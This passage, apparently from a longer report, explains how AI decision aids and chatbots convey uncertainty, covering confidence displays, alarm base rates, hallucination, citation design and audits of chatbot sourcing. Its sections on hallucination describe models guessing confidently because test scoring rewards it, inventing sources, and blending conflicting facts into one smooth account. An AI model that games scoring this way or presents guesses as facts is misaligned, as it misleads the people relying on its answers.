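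The evidence on overreliance is less reassuring. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, more transparency led people to reject less of the wrong advice. But in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, both the agent's reasoning and the uncertainty information helped people reject wrong advice.

Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the uncertainty in that kind of study concerns the inputs, for example whether fog will slow a vehicle down. Information about a specific input gives the user something to check, while an overall confidence level combines all the inputs and doesn't show where to start checking. This may be why the uncertainty information helped in one experiment and the confidence level didn't in the other, though no study covered here compared the two in the same task.

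In the 2024 study, combining transparency with a confidence level for each mission gave no extra benefit. An earlier experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2023) had given some reason to expect that low confidence would make people study the system's reasons more closely. Participants knew how reliable the aid was before each block of missions, and transparency helped them reject wrong advice in the blocks where reliability was low. A display that names the doubtful step ("Rain on route B not included") might work better than one that leaves the user to search three graphs for it.

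### Choosing a format

The team leader's drone could show its doubt in several ways, and each suits a different use.

| Format | Example | What she can do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "Person, 70%" | Compare it with a limit, or combine it with other evidence | It takes longer to read and can look more exact than the record behind it |
| Category | "Person: probable" | Sort many items quickly | She can't see differences within a category, and small differences across a boundary look large |
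| Range | "Body length 1.4 to 1.9 m" | See whether the true value could fall outside a limit | She may take the middle as exact |
| Ranked alternatives | "Person 70%, deer 25%, rock 5%" | See what else it could be and how to find out | Close alternatives take time to compare |
| Blurred or degraded symbol | A fuzzy outline of a person on the map | Spot doubtful items among many | She can't read a figure from it, or tell what kind of doubt it shows |

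Ranked alternatives help most when the second candidate would change what the user does. For example, if the second candidate for a warm patch is one of the searchers already on the hill, the user can radio the searchers to check.

Showing confidence in categories works badly when a boundary falls in the wrong place. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026), 104 people answered ten customer emails by choosing among eight prepared replies, which an AI system had ranked. One group saw a decimal score for each reply and the other saw a traffic light. For two of the emails, the system ranked the right reply second. In one case, the top two scores were 0.50 and 0.24, so the wrong reply had a yellow light and the right reply a red one. The right reply was chosen by 84% of the traffic-light group and 96% of the group with numbers.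 In the other case, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. Here, 88% of the traffic-light group chose the right reply, compared with 66% of the group with numbers.

It is plausible that red discouraged people from choosing a reply that deserved a look, and that two yellows made them judge for themselves. But Markus and colleagues made nine such comparisons, and none of the differences would remain significant after a strict correction for that number. A third email also produced a significant difference, which they can't explain. Workload didn't differ significantly between the groups. The experiment gives little reason to prefer either format, though it does justify testing where the boundaries fall.

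Ranges have mixed effects too. In Newendorp's experiment, adding uncertainty ranges to bars made participants less accurate, less confident and about 1.4 seconds slower. When the bars had ranges, participants did better with a recommendation than without one. Comparing two products on four criteria means weighing eight ranges against each other, which is hard. Comparing one range with one limit, such as the range for a river's level with the height of a bridge deck, is probably much easier.

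Some direct evidence supports using degraded symbols to show uncertainty. In *Utilizing Graphical Formats to Convey Uncertainty in a Decision-Making Task*, Finger and Bisantz (2002) had people judge whether contacts were hostile or friendly. Participants who saw only degraded or blended symbols did as well as those who also saw numerical probabilities, and better on some measures. A designer who already uses fading to show age should use a different effect for doubtful identity, such as blending the hostile and friendly symbols, and explain it in a legend.

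Combining formats doesn't have to slow people down. In a smaller experiment, Price had 29 participants identify confidence levels while playing a block-matching game. They read a pie chart in 1.60 seconds when it included the number and 1.98 seconds when it didn't. But they only had to recognize 25%, 50% or 75%, so the times show how quickly people can read a display, not whether they would use it well.

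A format can also make an answer look more certain than it is. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues had 56 people look for an object among 48 in a room while wearing augmented-reality headsets, which draw graphics over the wearer's view. An arrow or a small map helped more than a picture of the target. For one group the cue was wrong 17% of the time, and when it was wrong, people followed the most effective type of cue most blindly. An arrow pointing at one object can't show that the system is unsure, so when confidence is low, it may be safer to highlight the two or three most likely objects.

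### Which number to show beside an alarm

Suppose the drone's software examines 1,000 warm patches, or contacts, over a season, and 5% of them are people. It raises an alarm for 90% of the people and 10% of the other contacts.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not a person | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

An alarm is therefore right in

$$\frac{45}{45+95}\approx 32\%$$

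of cases. The software gets 900 of the 1,000 contacts right, but a "90% accurate" label would mislead the leader just as it would mislead the clinic's staff about infection alarms. Overall accuracy is a poor guide in any case. Software that never raised an alarm would be right about 950 contacts and would find nobody.

The useful number is the chance that this particular result is right, which depends on whether the system gave an alarm. Beside an alarm, the display could show "about 1 in 3 such alarms is a person". About 1 in 170 contacts without an alarm is a person.

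Du, Huang and Yang (2020), in *Not All Information Is Equal*, compared these kinds of numbers. Their 60 participants performed a tracking task while looking for threats using an imperfect detector. Some learned how often its alarms and its all-clears were right, some learned its overall likelihood of being right, and some learned what share of threats it caught and what share of safe cases it cleared. The first two groups relied on the detector more appropriately and scored higher than the third. The overall likelihood worked in that task, but in the drone's case it would be 90%, as misleading as the detection rate.

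An alarm with a 32% chance of being right is still worth acting on. If climbing the slope is certain to show whether someone is there, sending a team is worthwhile whenever missing a person would be more than about three times as bad as a wasted climb, as it obviously would be for a missing walker. The leader also needs the 32% figure to plan, because she should expect about two wasted climbs for every person found and keep enough rested searchers for the next alarm.

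The figure depends on how common the target is, so the display has to use the rate for the place and season rather than a figure from the vendor's tests. If nobody knows the rate, a count of recent alarms is a reasonable substitute, provided that someone recorded how each alarm turned out. For example, if 16 of the last 50 alarms were people, the true share is between about 21% and 46% (95% Wilson interval).

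One figure for all alarms also hides differences between them. Suppose the software's scores divide the 140 alarms into 40 strong ones, 30 of which are people, and 100 weak ones, 15 of which are people. A strong alarm is then right 75% of the time and a weak one 15%. The leader could send a team to the strong alarms at once and send the drone back for a closer look at the weak ones.

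## Why a chatbot's answer hides the cues

A driver asks a chatbot built on a large language model whether a six-tonne lorry can cross a bridge on a country road. The chatbot answers, "Yes. The bridge has a weight limit of 7.5 tonnes and is open all year." The reply is easy to read and answers the question, but the driver can't tell who set the limit or when, or whether the figure came from the council's website or had no source.

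The fifth of the five ironies in Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* is that the more naturally an AI system communicates, the less able people are to judge how far to trust it. A natural-language answer leaves out the source and the other cues, and it sounds equally confident in its sound and unsound parts. Because the system blends many sources, nobody knows how reliable the result is, even if some of the sources are good. Endsley adds that many people already believe AI systems are more capable than they are.

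An even tone makes errors slow to find. A reader with time to check only some of the claims can't start with the weakest, as she could if each had a confidence label. Checking every claim is rarely practical. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a finding that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking.

Endsley's evidence on accuracy comes from a January 2023 test in which OpenAI's ChatGPT produced false narratives for 80 of 100 questions about known misinformation. Models have improved a great deal since then. Endsley expected them to, but argued that people would still need cues, partly because the more reliable an automated system is, the less likely its overseers are to notice what they need to know when it fails. She calls this the automation conundrum. For example, a driver who has had fifty correct answers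 about bridges has little reason to check the next one.

### How each cue is lost

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in many documents. After each batch of documents, the training software slightly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Each document affects many weights, and later documents change the same weights again. The finished model may reproduce the bridge's weight limit correctly, but it contains no record of which document the figure came from. Researchers can only roughly estimate which documents influenced an answer.

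If the driver asks, "Where did you get that?", a chatbot that hasn't searched the web has nothing to look up. It generates a reply the same way it generated the weight limit. The reply may name a council page that exists and gives the figure, or one that doesn't exist.

A chatbot's answer also doesn't show how often the topic came up in training, which affects how much the model learned about it. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to questions about invented concepts, cites several studies showing that models are more likely to fabricate information about a concept if it was rare in their training data. A famous bridge may appear in thousands of documents and a country bridge in two, but a chatbot can describe both equally fluently.

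A chatbot's answer loses the dates of its sources because the training documents come from many different years. Suppose the council set the limit at 7.5 tonnes in 2016 and lowered it to 3 tonnes in 2025. Fifty websites may still give the old figure when only one gives the new one, and a model tends to reproduce the figure that appears most often in its training data. Knowing the training cutoff, the date after which those data contain little or nothing, doesn't help the driver much. From a cutoff of January 2026, he can infer that the figure is probably no newer, but it could be ten years older.

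When documents disagree, a model can easily write one smooth account. It may give only the more common figure, or it may write something like "7.5 tonnes, reduced to 3 tonnes in winter", which reconciles the two figures with a rule that no council ever made. A reader who saw the two pages side by side would have noticed the conflict. Both numbers in the blended sentence come from the documents, so even a partial check might seem to confirm it, although the connection between them is false.

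Noise is lost at the last step, when the software turns probabilities into text. As a model writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. For the weight limit, it might give "7.5" a probability of 40% and "3" a probability of 35%. The software picks one and prints it in the same type as a figure with a probability near 100%. A person who remembered the limit this poorly would probably hesitate or say "I think".

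### Why models guess

In the bridge example, "I don't know" might be a better answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, explains why chatbots give this answer less often than they should. The paper uses "hallucination" for a plausible but false statement that a model produces when it is uncertain. Its argument has two parts.

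The first part concerns the initial training, in which a model learns to produce text like the text it has seen. If nothing in its training lets it distinguish true statements about the bridge from false ones, it will produce some false ones even without any special defect.

The second part is that developers then tune models to do well on tests, and most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 700 of a test's 1,000 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It would score 700 with no errors if it answered "I don't know" to the other 300. Guessing would raise its score to about 760 and move it up the leaderboard, but it would also produce about 240 errors.

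Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main tests are scored. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggests one point for a right answer, none for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If an error costs $c$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right pays off only when

$$p-c(1-p)>0,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

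If a wrong answer loses one point, a model should guess only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. On the 1,000-question test, the guessing model would now score 520, compared with 700 for the model that abstains instead of guessing.

Readers could still spot a model's guesses if they sounded different from the things it knows, but another part of training makes that less likely. Many developers have people compare answers and then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), these raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance.

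The argument from test scores identifies an incentive but doesn't measure how many errors that incentive causes. Developers have also reduced the problem without waiting for new tests. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, reports that GPT-5, then the company's main model, produces significantly fewer hallucinations but still produces some.

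### What ChatGPT shows now

When Endsley wrote her article, chatbots mostly answered from their weights. Many now also use retrieval, fetching documents when a user asks a question so that the model can base its answer on them. Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity all search the web and link to sources. Their displays differ and often change, so the details below apply only to ChatGPT.

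OpenAI added search to ChatGPT in 2024. *Introducing ChatGPT search* describes links to sources in the conversation and a Sources button that opens a list of references. This partly answers Endsley's complaint that the source disappears. If the chatbot links the bridge's weight limit to a council page, the driver can open the page and look for a date.

Whether ChatGPT searches the web and shows its sources still varies from answer to answer. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, it may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and answers that use a search "may include citations". Users can open the list of sources "when available". OpenAI warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and tells users to open the source, check that it supports the answer and see when it was published or updated.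 Users therefore have to find the date themselves, which is a separate task from checking that the page supports the answer.

OpenAI is stricter with other companies, requiring developers who build on its search tool to make inline citations clearly visible and clickable. The tool supplies each source's URL and title, and the place in the answer where the model used it. The documentation doesn't list a publication date, so a developer who wants to show one will have to get it from the page.

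ChatGPT's list of sources may have become harder to find. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026) reported in August that the Sources button sometimes appeared only inside a three-dot menu. It wasn't clear whether this was a test or a permanent change. Links within an answer are a better cue than a separate list because they show which source goes with which claim.

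An answer's sources are easier to see than the search that found them. ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more queries before sending it to a search provider. It may add the user's approximate location or details saved from earlier conversations. In OpenAI's example, a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, and ChatGPT searches for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". That is probably what this user wants, but two people who type the same question may get answers based on different searches, and neither can tell this from the answer.

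Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT citations change when hidden search pipelines switch* reports that Chris Green ran 1,000 prompts up to ten times each and found that ChatGPT drew on several retrieval services. For 11.6% of the prompts, the main service changed between runs. The overlap in web addresses between runs was 0.273 when the service stayed the same and 0.149 when it changed. If 1 means identical lists, even runs with the same service produced mostly different pages. A driver who saw two answers based on such different evidence might trust either one less, but he normally sees only one.

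Suganthan Mohanadasan inspected the data ChatGPT exchanged with his account. He found that the system fetched some pages without showing them to the user. When official prices were hard for software to read, it also appeared to use third-party websites instead. A user who sees a reseller's price can't tell whether the system chose the reseller's page over the manufacturer's or failed to read the manufacturer's. ChatGPT also answered some questions without searching, even when they seemed to call for current information. These observations come from two days of traffic on one account, so they are better evidence that these things can happen than of how often they do.

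An answer without links is ambiguous in the same way as a blank square on a fire map. The system may not have searched, or it may have searched without citing what it found. A line reading "Answered without a web search" would remove the doubt.

| Cue | Answer from the weights alone | Answer after a web search |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Nothing reliable to link to | Links to some of the pages |
| Conditions | Training out of sight | Rewritten queries and unreadable pages missing from the answer |
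| Recency | Mixed dates, with few facts later than the cutoff | Dates usually on the cited pages, if anywhere |
| Conflicting data | Often one smooth account | Often one smooth account, though the user can open the cited pages |
| Noise or ambiguity | A guess can read like a fact | A misread page can read like one the model understood |

A chatbot sometimes mentions a dispute or a doubt in its answer. Some products also provide more detail for users willing to wait. OpenAI says that "deep research", a mode that may take several minutes, produces long summaries that often include citations and reasoning steps. These can give a reader much more to check. But reasoning steps written for a reader are not a complete log of the work, and they may leave out the fact that a page failed to load.

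### What people use instead

Readers can easily check that an answer lacks a date or a source. Experiments are needed to show whether this leads people to misjudge the answer, and Endsley's article doesn't report any that compare a conversational answer with the same information in another form. Later studies suggest that people rely on the remaining cues, including speed, reputation, friendliness and detail.

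In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) studied how people judge confidence when nobody states it. In the first of seven experiments, 113 participants watched an agent choose which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident the agent seemed, from 0 to 100. They believed another person had made some of the choices and a robot had made the rest, but the same rules generated both sets.

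Participants thought the agents were more confident when they answered quickly, when the task was easy and when the answer was right, all of which are sensible cues for judging a person's confidence. They also rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46, although the two performed identically. In a later experiment with no pictures of the agents, participants gave ratings of 57 when an agent was merely labelled a "computer algorithm", compared with 48 for a person. The gap was smaller for questions about which of two countries had more people (63 to 59), and there was no overall gap when the agents judged emotions from faces.

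The last experiment tested whether presumed ability causes the difference. Participants first watched one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54%. Both were then right 65% of the time, but participants still rated the first as more confident, by 59 to 55. Similarly, a chatbot that writes excellent letters might seem confident about weight limits too.

These judgements can affect decisions. In an experiment, 52 participants made a choice and then received advice from either a person or an algorithm. When the advice contradicted their choice, they changed their minds about 30% of the time, and more often when the advice came from the algorithm.

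None of the agents in these experiments was a chatbot, and none expressed an opinion in words. If the results carry over to chatbots, speed would be a particularly bad cue. A chatbot answers faster when it doesn't search, so an answer from its weights alone might look more confident than one based on six web pages. A user who knows searching takes time might draw the opposite conclusion, but the experiments don't test this. In HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, Colombatto said that people also convey confidence through tone of voice, facial expression and posture, which most AI systems lack.

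*Chat but Verify*, a Penn State study by Liao and Sundar, tests Endsley's irony more directly. Liao and Sundar varied how conversational an AI health assistant was. Each of 477 participants chose a question from a list, received an answer containing false information and rated its credibility. Some of the false information was absurd, such as a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the false information more credible when the assistant was highly conversational.

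Liao and Sundar attribute the effect to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A conversational style makes this belief less likely to come to mind. Endsley describes a different mechanism, in which people trust wrongly because natural language removes the cues they need. In the experiment, the style itself was a misleading cue. Both explanations could be true, but if Liao and Sundar are right, adding a source and a date may not be enough to offset a conversational style.

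The experiment also compared four conditions: no verification tool, a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a button that participants had to click to continue, and a button they could ignore. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that trust fell only among participants who clicked a button to check the information, not among those who just saw the icon. Nearly half of the participants given the optional button clicked it.

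The result for the optional button is hard to interpret because people who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with. The compulsory button avoids that problem, but McVerry doesn't report its effect separately. More importantly, every participant received false information, so any drop in trust counted as an improvement. The experiment therefore can't show whether the buttons would also have made people doubt correct answers.

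In a study by Yazan and colleagues, 199 participants answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was right about three of them and wrong about the others. The chatbot's style was either warm or neutral, and participants could consult any other website. They agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when its style was warm.

Whether participants checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some people always checked and others never did, as one would expect if the answers gave little indication of when to check. The pay may also have affected whether they checked, because ten pence per question is a weak reason to spend several minutes on research.

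A detailed answer can also hide what is missing. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party. Participants could request a plan written by GPT-4, and did so for 81% of events. The researchers had removed one important step from each of these plans without telling the participants.

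The advice made plans longer and more complete. Plans by people who took it covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for people who declined it. But people who took the advice were less likely to notice the missing step, which only 15% of their plans included, compared with 30% of the plans made without advice. Participants' confidence in the AI or in themselves had no clear relation to whether they included the step.

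Participants chose whether to take the advice, so those who declined it may have been better planners. GPT-4 also scored the plans, and most people missed the step whether or not they took the advice. In a second study, researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Receiving it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves, which is worrying if a plan that feels more complete is missing something.

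### Web pages and experts leave out sources too

Many web pages have no author or date, and doctors rarely name the trials behind the medicines they recommend. If people manage with these sources, it may seem unfair to expect more from a chatbot.

The comparison with web pages is partly right. In research that Yazan and colleagues review, people generally did about equally well on search tasks with chatbots as with search engines, and with less effort. In five experiments on false news, searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. A driver who looks up the bridge's limit himself may well find one of the fifty pages that give the old limit.

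Even a poor web page gives readers cues for judging it. It has an address, a design and other pages around it, and a search engine lists it beside pages that may contradict it. A reader who finds a website careless can avoid it next time. A chatbot may combine that website with a good one in a single sentence, so the reader can't tell which source to avoid. Presentation also seems to matter. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anderl and colleagues in which people found information more credible, and were worse at detecting inaccuracies in it, when it came in a conversation rather than as static text. They also cite a study in which people trusted ChatGPT more than Google even though ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent.

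People also trust sources for reasons other than their references. In an interview published by Penn State, Sundar said that users trusted Wikipedia because anyone who finds a mistake can correct it, and ChatGPT because they could have a human conversation with it. Open editing has some connection with accuracy, but a pleasant conversation has very little.

Human experts also differ from chatbots in giving people more to judge than the words of an answer. A doctor has a licence, a name and a limited field, and may lose patients or face a complaint if she is often wrong. Her patients can see her hesitate. She may not remember where she learned something, but she can often say whether she read it in a guideline or saw it in her own patients. None of this guarantees that she is right, and a confident doctor can be badly mistaken.

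How many cues a chatbot hides depends on what it replaces. A person who would otherwise have asked an anonymous forum may lose few cues, and may even gain some if the chatbot links to its sources. A hospital that replaces a signed and dated dosing guideline with a chatbot takes away the name and date its nurses used to check.

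## Putting source, date and disagreement back into a chatbot's answer

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), the largest professional association in Endsley's field, makes eleven recommendations in *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*. Two of them concern cues that chatbots tend to hide. Recommendation 1 is that developers should tell users when a computer produced something, and that "the source of information used for its outputs must be specifically identified." Recommendation 6 is that systems must keep users informed about several things, including "the reliability of the underlying data or sensors that feed the AI". HFES repeated both recommendations in 2025 in *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership*, a submission to the US government.

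Recommendation 6 is one of the extra rules HFES proposes for safety-critical uses such as flying and healthcare. It would cover a chatbot that helps nurses check doses, but probably not one that suggests restaurants.

Neither recommendation mentions the date of a source or disagreement between sources. A chatbot that answers from its weights can't follow recommendation 1 for each claim, because the model has no record of which document a claim came from. The developer can have the chatbot either search for a source or label the claim as having none.

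### Source

Suppose a chatbot states a bridge's weight limit and lists four web pages at the end of its answer, only one of which gives the limit. A driver who opens them in random order will read 2.5 pages on average before finding it. If none of them gives the limit, he has to read all four to learn that. If the answer instead has a link right after the weight limit, he has to open only that page to see whether it supports the figure.

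The link should also show what kind of source it leads to. HFES says users should be able to distinguish, for example, "AI system, peer reviewed reference, individual opinion". *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC of how four chatbots answer news questions, reports that Gemini used a satirical radio segment as a serious source when Radio France asked it about Elon Musk. Labelling the link "satire" would have alerted readers. Gemini attributed another claim to a Wikipedia page, which attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled newspaper article. The label should have named the newspaper first, because Wikipedia was only repeating the claim.

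Showing a publisher's name can mislead readers as much as leaving it out. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, audited 168 election answers from seven chatbots. In 48.2% of the answers, the chatbot cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

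NewsGuard sells reliability labels, so it benefits from showing that readers need them. It announced in May 2026 that its ratings had begun to appear with ChatGPT and Gemini responses. A rating is quick to read, but readers have to trust the company that assigned it. A description such as "news site run by a political network" takes more room but gives readers a fact they can check.

There is little evidence on whether such labels improve judgement. In *UI Remix* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026), 24 people tried a design tool that showed the ratings, download counts and developers of the app screens it retrieved as examples. They reported that this made them more confident about adapting the examples, but the study didn't test whether their confidence was justified.

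A tap on a claim's link should show the passage that supports it, such as the council's sentence about the weight limit, so that the reader doesn't have to search a long page. The software should copy this passage from the page instead of having the model write it out. EBU and BBC journalists checked 1,053 answers with direct quotations and found significant problems with the accuracy of the quotations in 12% of the answers.

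The same applies to web addresses. The sample instructions in *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how AI search systems choose which documents to cite, tell the model to cite sources only by the identifiers that the search tool returned. The software can then turn each identifier into a link and remove any that the model invented, since those won't match the search results. An invented address may look normal if the model writes it directly.

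### Conditions

A list of citations isn't a full record of the search behind it, as *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) and *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) caution.

One line under the answer could supply most of what is missing: "Searched for 'Mill Lane bridge weight limit'. Read 4 pages. The council's road-closures page didn't load." If the county has two Mill Lanes, the driver can see from the query that the chatbot may have found the wrong one. He can also try the closures page himself, since a page that blocks automated software often opens in a person's browser.

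The software should fill in this line from its own log, because a line generated by the model might describe a search that never took place.

The reader also needs to know which statements have no source. Suppose the chatbot tells the driver that the limit is 3 tonnes, that his lorry weighs 6 tonnes and that he therefore can't cross. The conclusion needs no link, because he can check it from the two weights. But if the chatbot also states that the bridge is open all year, it should link to a page that supports this. If it found no such page, it should leave the statement out or mark it "no source found".

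The instructions in *CITECHOICE* require the model to cite every factual sentence and to say what is missing instead of guessing. They also forbid it to cite a page it saw only as a snippet in the search results. A model may not always follow them, so the software should check for factual sentences without a citation and mark them. Otherwise a missing citation could mean either that the chatbot found nothing or that it failed to cite what it found.

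### Dates

The EBU and BBC audit includes several errors that a date beside the link would have exposed. Asked about bird flu, Copilot said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, but its source was a BBC article from 2006. The label "BBC, 2006" takes up almost no space and would have let the reader see the problem without opening the article.

A web page can have several dates. A council may publish a notice in March about a limit that takes effect in May, and a travel site may put "updated 2026" on a page whose facts are ten years old. The best date to show is when the fact began to apply, if the page gives it, and the next best is the publication date. If the page gives neither, "undated" is better than the date the software fetched the page, which would make every source look new.

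Stories that change quickly need a date for each claim. When chatbots answered how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar, 47% of the answers had a significant problem other than sourcing. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, found that chatbots often combine articles published at different times. Suppose an article reports 1,000 dead and 2,000 missing on Monday, and another reports 2,500 dead on Thursday. The sentence "2,500 people have died and 2,000 are missing" probably counts some people twice. Writing "2,500 dead (Thursday), 2,000 missing (Monday)" lets the reader see that the figures shouldn't be combined.

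The date of the search also matters because people save and forward answers. A reader who opens one a month later needs to know that nobody has updated it.

An answer based on training data needs a warning. Giving only the training cutoff isn't enough, and "Not checked online. This figure may be years old" is clearer. The warning should appear only on answers it applies to, or people will stop reading it. For something like a weight limit, it is better for the chatbot to search online than to show a warning.

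### Disagreement

If the council lowered the bridge's limit from 7.5 to 3 tonnes in 2025 and fifty websites still give the old figure, the sources don't really disagree, because the old figure was once correct. The answer should describe a change: "3 tonnes since 2025. Many websites still give the old limit of 7.5." The second sentence is worth the space because the driver may have seen the old figure and, without an explanation, might decide the chatbot was wrong.

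Two current sources can also conflict. If the council's notice gives a limit of 3 tonnes and a photograph taken last week shows a 7.5-tonne limit on the sign, the chatbot should give both figures, each with its source. The driver can then ring the council. The chatbot shouldn't invent an explanation to reconcile them, such as a different limit in winter.

Chatbots seem to handle known falsehoods better than open debates. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. All the chatbots rejected the premise, and Gemini also told the reader who was making the rival claim by attributing the story to a Russian disinformation campaign. Across all the questions, chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters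 of the time. They did better than search engines, while the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse.

A question with a false premise has a right answer, which fact-checkers had often already published, but many disputes have no single right answer. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested AI search engines and deep-research modes on debate questions, where people can reasonably hold different positions. Both often gave one-sided answers. The deep-research modes sounded less overconfident than the search engines but were still highly one-sided. That test is a year older than NPR's, so newer models may do better. Neither study tested the bridge problem directly, which would mean giving a system an outdated document and a current one and checking whether it told the reader about both.

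Balanced answers may not reduce people's trust much, even when they include views those people reject. In *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025), participants trusted politically moderate answers about as much as answers that confirmed their own beliefs, and more than answers that challenged them. The study's moderate answers aren't the same as a list of rival claims, though, so the evidence is indirect.

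A rival claim is worth including if it could change what the reader does or if they are likely to come across it elsewhere. Naming who makes the claim reduces the risk of false balance. For example, "Russia blames Ukraine" gives the reader a reason for caution that "some say Ukraine was responsible" doesn't.

### When a citation supports its claim

A link helps the reader judge a claim only if the page behind it supports the claim. Researchers use two measures to test this. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and cites one source for each of eight. Six of the eight sources support their claims. Citation recall is the share of claims that have support, and citation precision is the share of citations that give it:

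$$\text{recall}=\frac{6}{10}=60\%\qquad\text{precision}=\frac{6}{8}=75\%$$

Either figure can be misleading on its own, as three answers with ten claims each show.

| Citations in the answer | Citations that support their claim | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 60% | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 6 | 60% | 60% |

The answer in the second row has perfect precision, although nine of its claims have no source. The answer in the third row has the same recall as the first but would send the reader to four useless pages instead of two.

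When there are thousands of answers to check, another AI model often judges whether each source supports its claim. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI research tools, instructs the judge to go through the text sentence by sentence, sort the citations into supporting and non-supporting, and record whether each sentence is fully supported. If only a source's title is available, the judge counts the source as supporting when the title suggests that it is relevant. A page titled "Weight limits on county bridges" would then count as support for "7.5 tonnes" even if the limit given on the page was 3 tonnes. Precision measured this way may therefore be too high.

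Neither measure shows whether a claim is true. If an answer gives the old limit and links to a website that also gives it, the citation supports the claim, but the driver may still damage the bridge. The measures also count every claim equally, so an answer could score 90% with the weight limit as its only unsupported claim. An auditor should separately score the claim on which the decision depends.

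Software can also write an answer first and then search for pages that support it, so a supporting page isn't necessarily where the claim came from. Such a page may be enough for a reader who wants to check the weight limit. But a search for pages that agree with an answer is unlikely to find pages that contradict it, so it can hide disagreement between sources.

### What audits found

Some links don't lead to a source. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025) reports a test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search engines excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. According to Techzine's *AI search engines distribute false info about news*, more than 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong. The error rate was 37% for Perplexity, 67% for ChatGPT and 94% for Grok 3. More than half of the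 responses from Gemini and Grok 3 led to invented or broken addresses. Identifying an article from an excerpt is an unusual task, so these rates don't show how often ordinary answers have bad links.

Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, ran a test closer to ordinary use. Each day for a month in 2025, he asked seven chatbots for the five most important news events in Quebec and the address of a source for each. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* (2026) reports that he collected 839 addresses. Only 311 led to an article, and 142 of those articles matched the chatbot's summary, about one in six of all the addresses collected. He used a single prompt about one province's news, and chatbots may do better with subjects that more websites cover.

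In the much larger EBU and BBC audit, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers that the free versions of four chatbots gave in May and June 2025. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. These figures include answers without any source, so they aren't error rates for citations. Each prompt included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have pushed the chatbot towards pages that didn't fit. The graders knew the subjects well, but they worked for organizations that have a stake in how chatbots use their news.

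The BBC compared its share of the answers with an earlier round from December 2024. The proportion with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%, and the proportion with problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. Answers with no direct link to a source fell from 25 of 362 to one of 237, but 47% of Gemini's BBC answers in the second round still had significant sourcing problems. Adding a link appears to be much easier than making sure it supports the claim.

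Chatbots that do more research also have this problem. Venkit and colleagues found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems they tested, and that large fractions of statements had no support in the listed sources. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined AI-Q, a deep-research system in which one AI agent directs others that search and take notes. In its reports, 87.6% of citations were sound (citation precision), but only 64.5% of claims were supported (citation recall).

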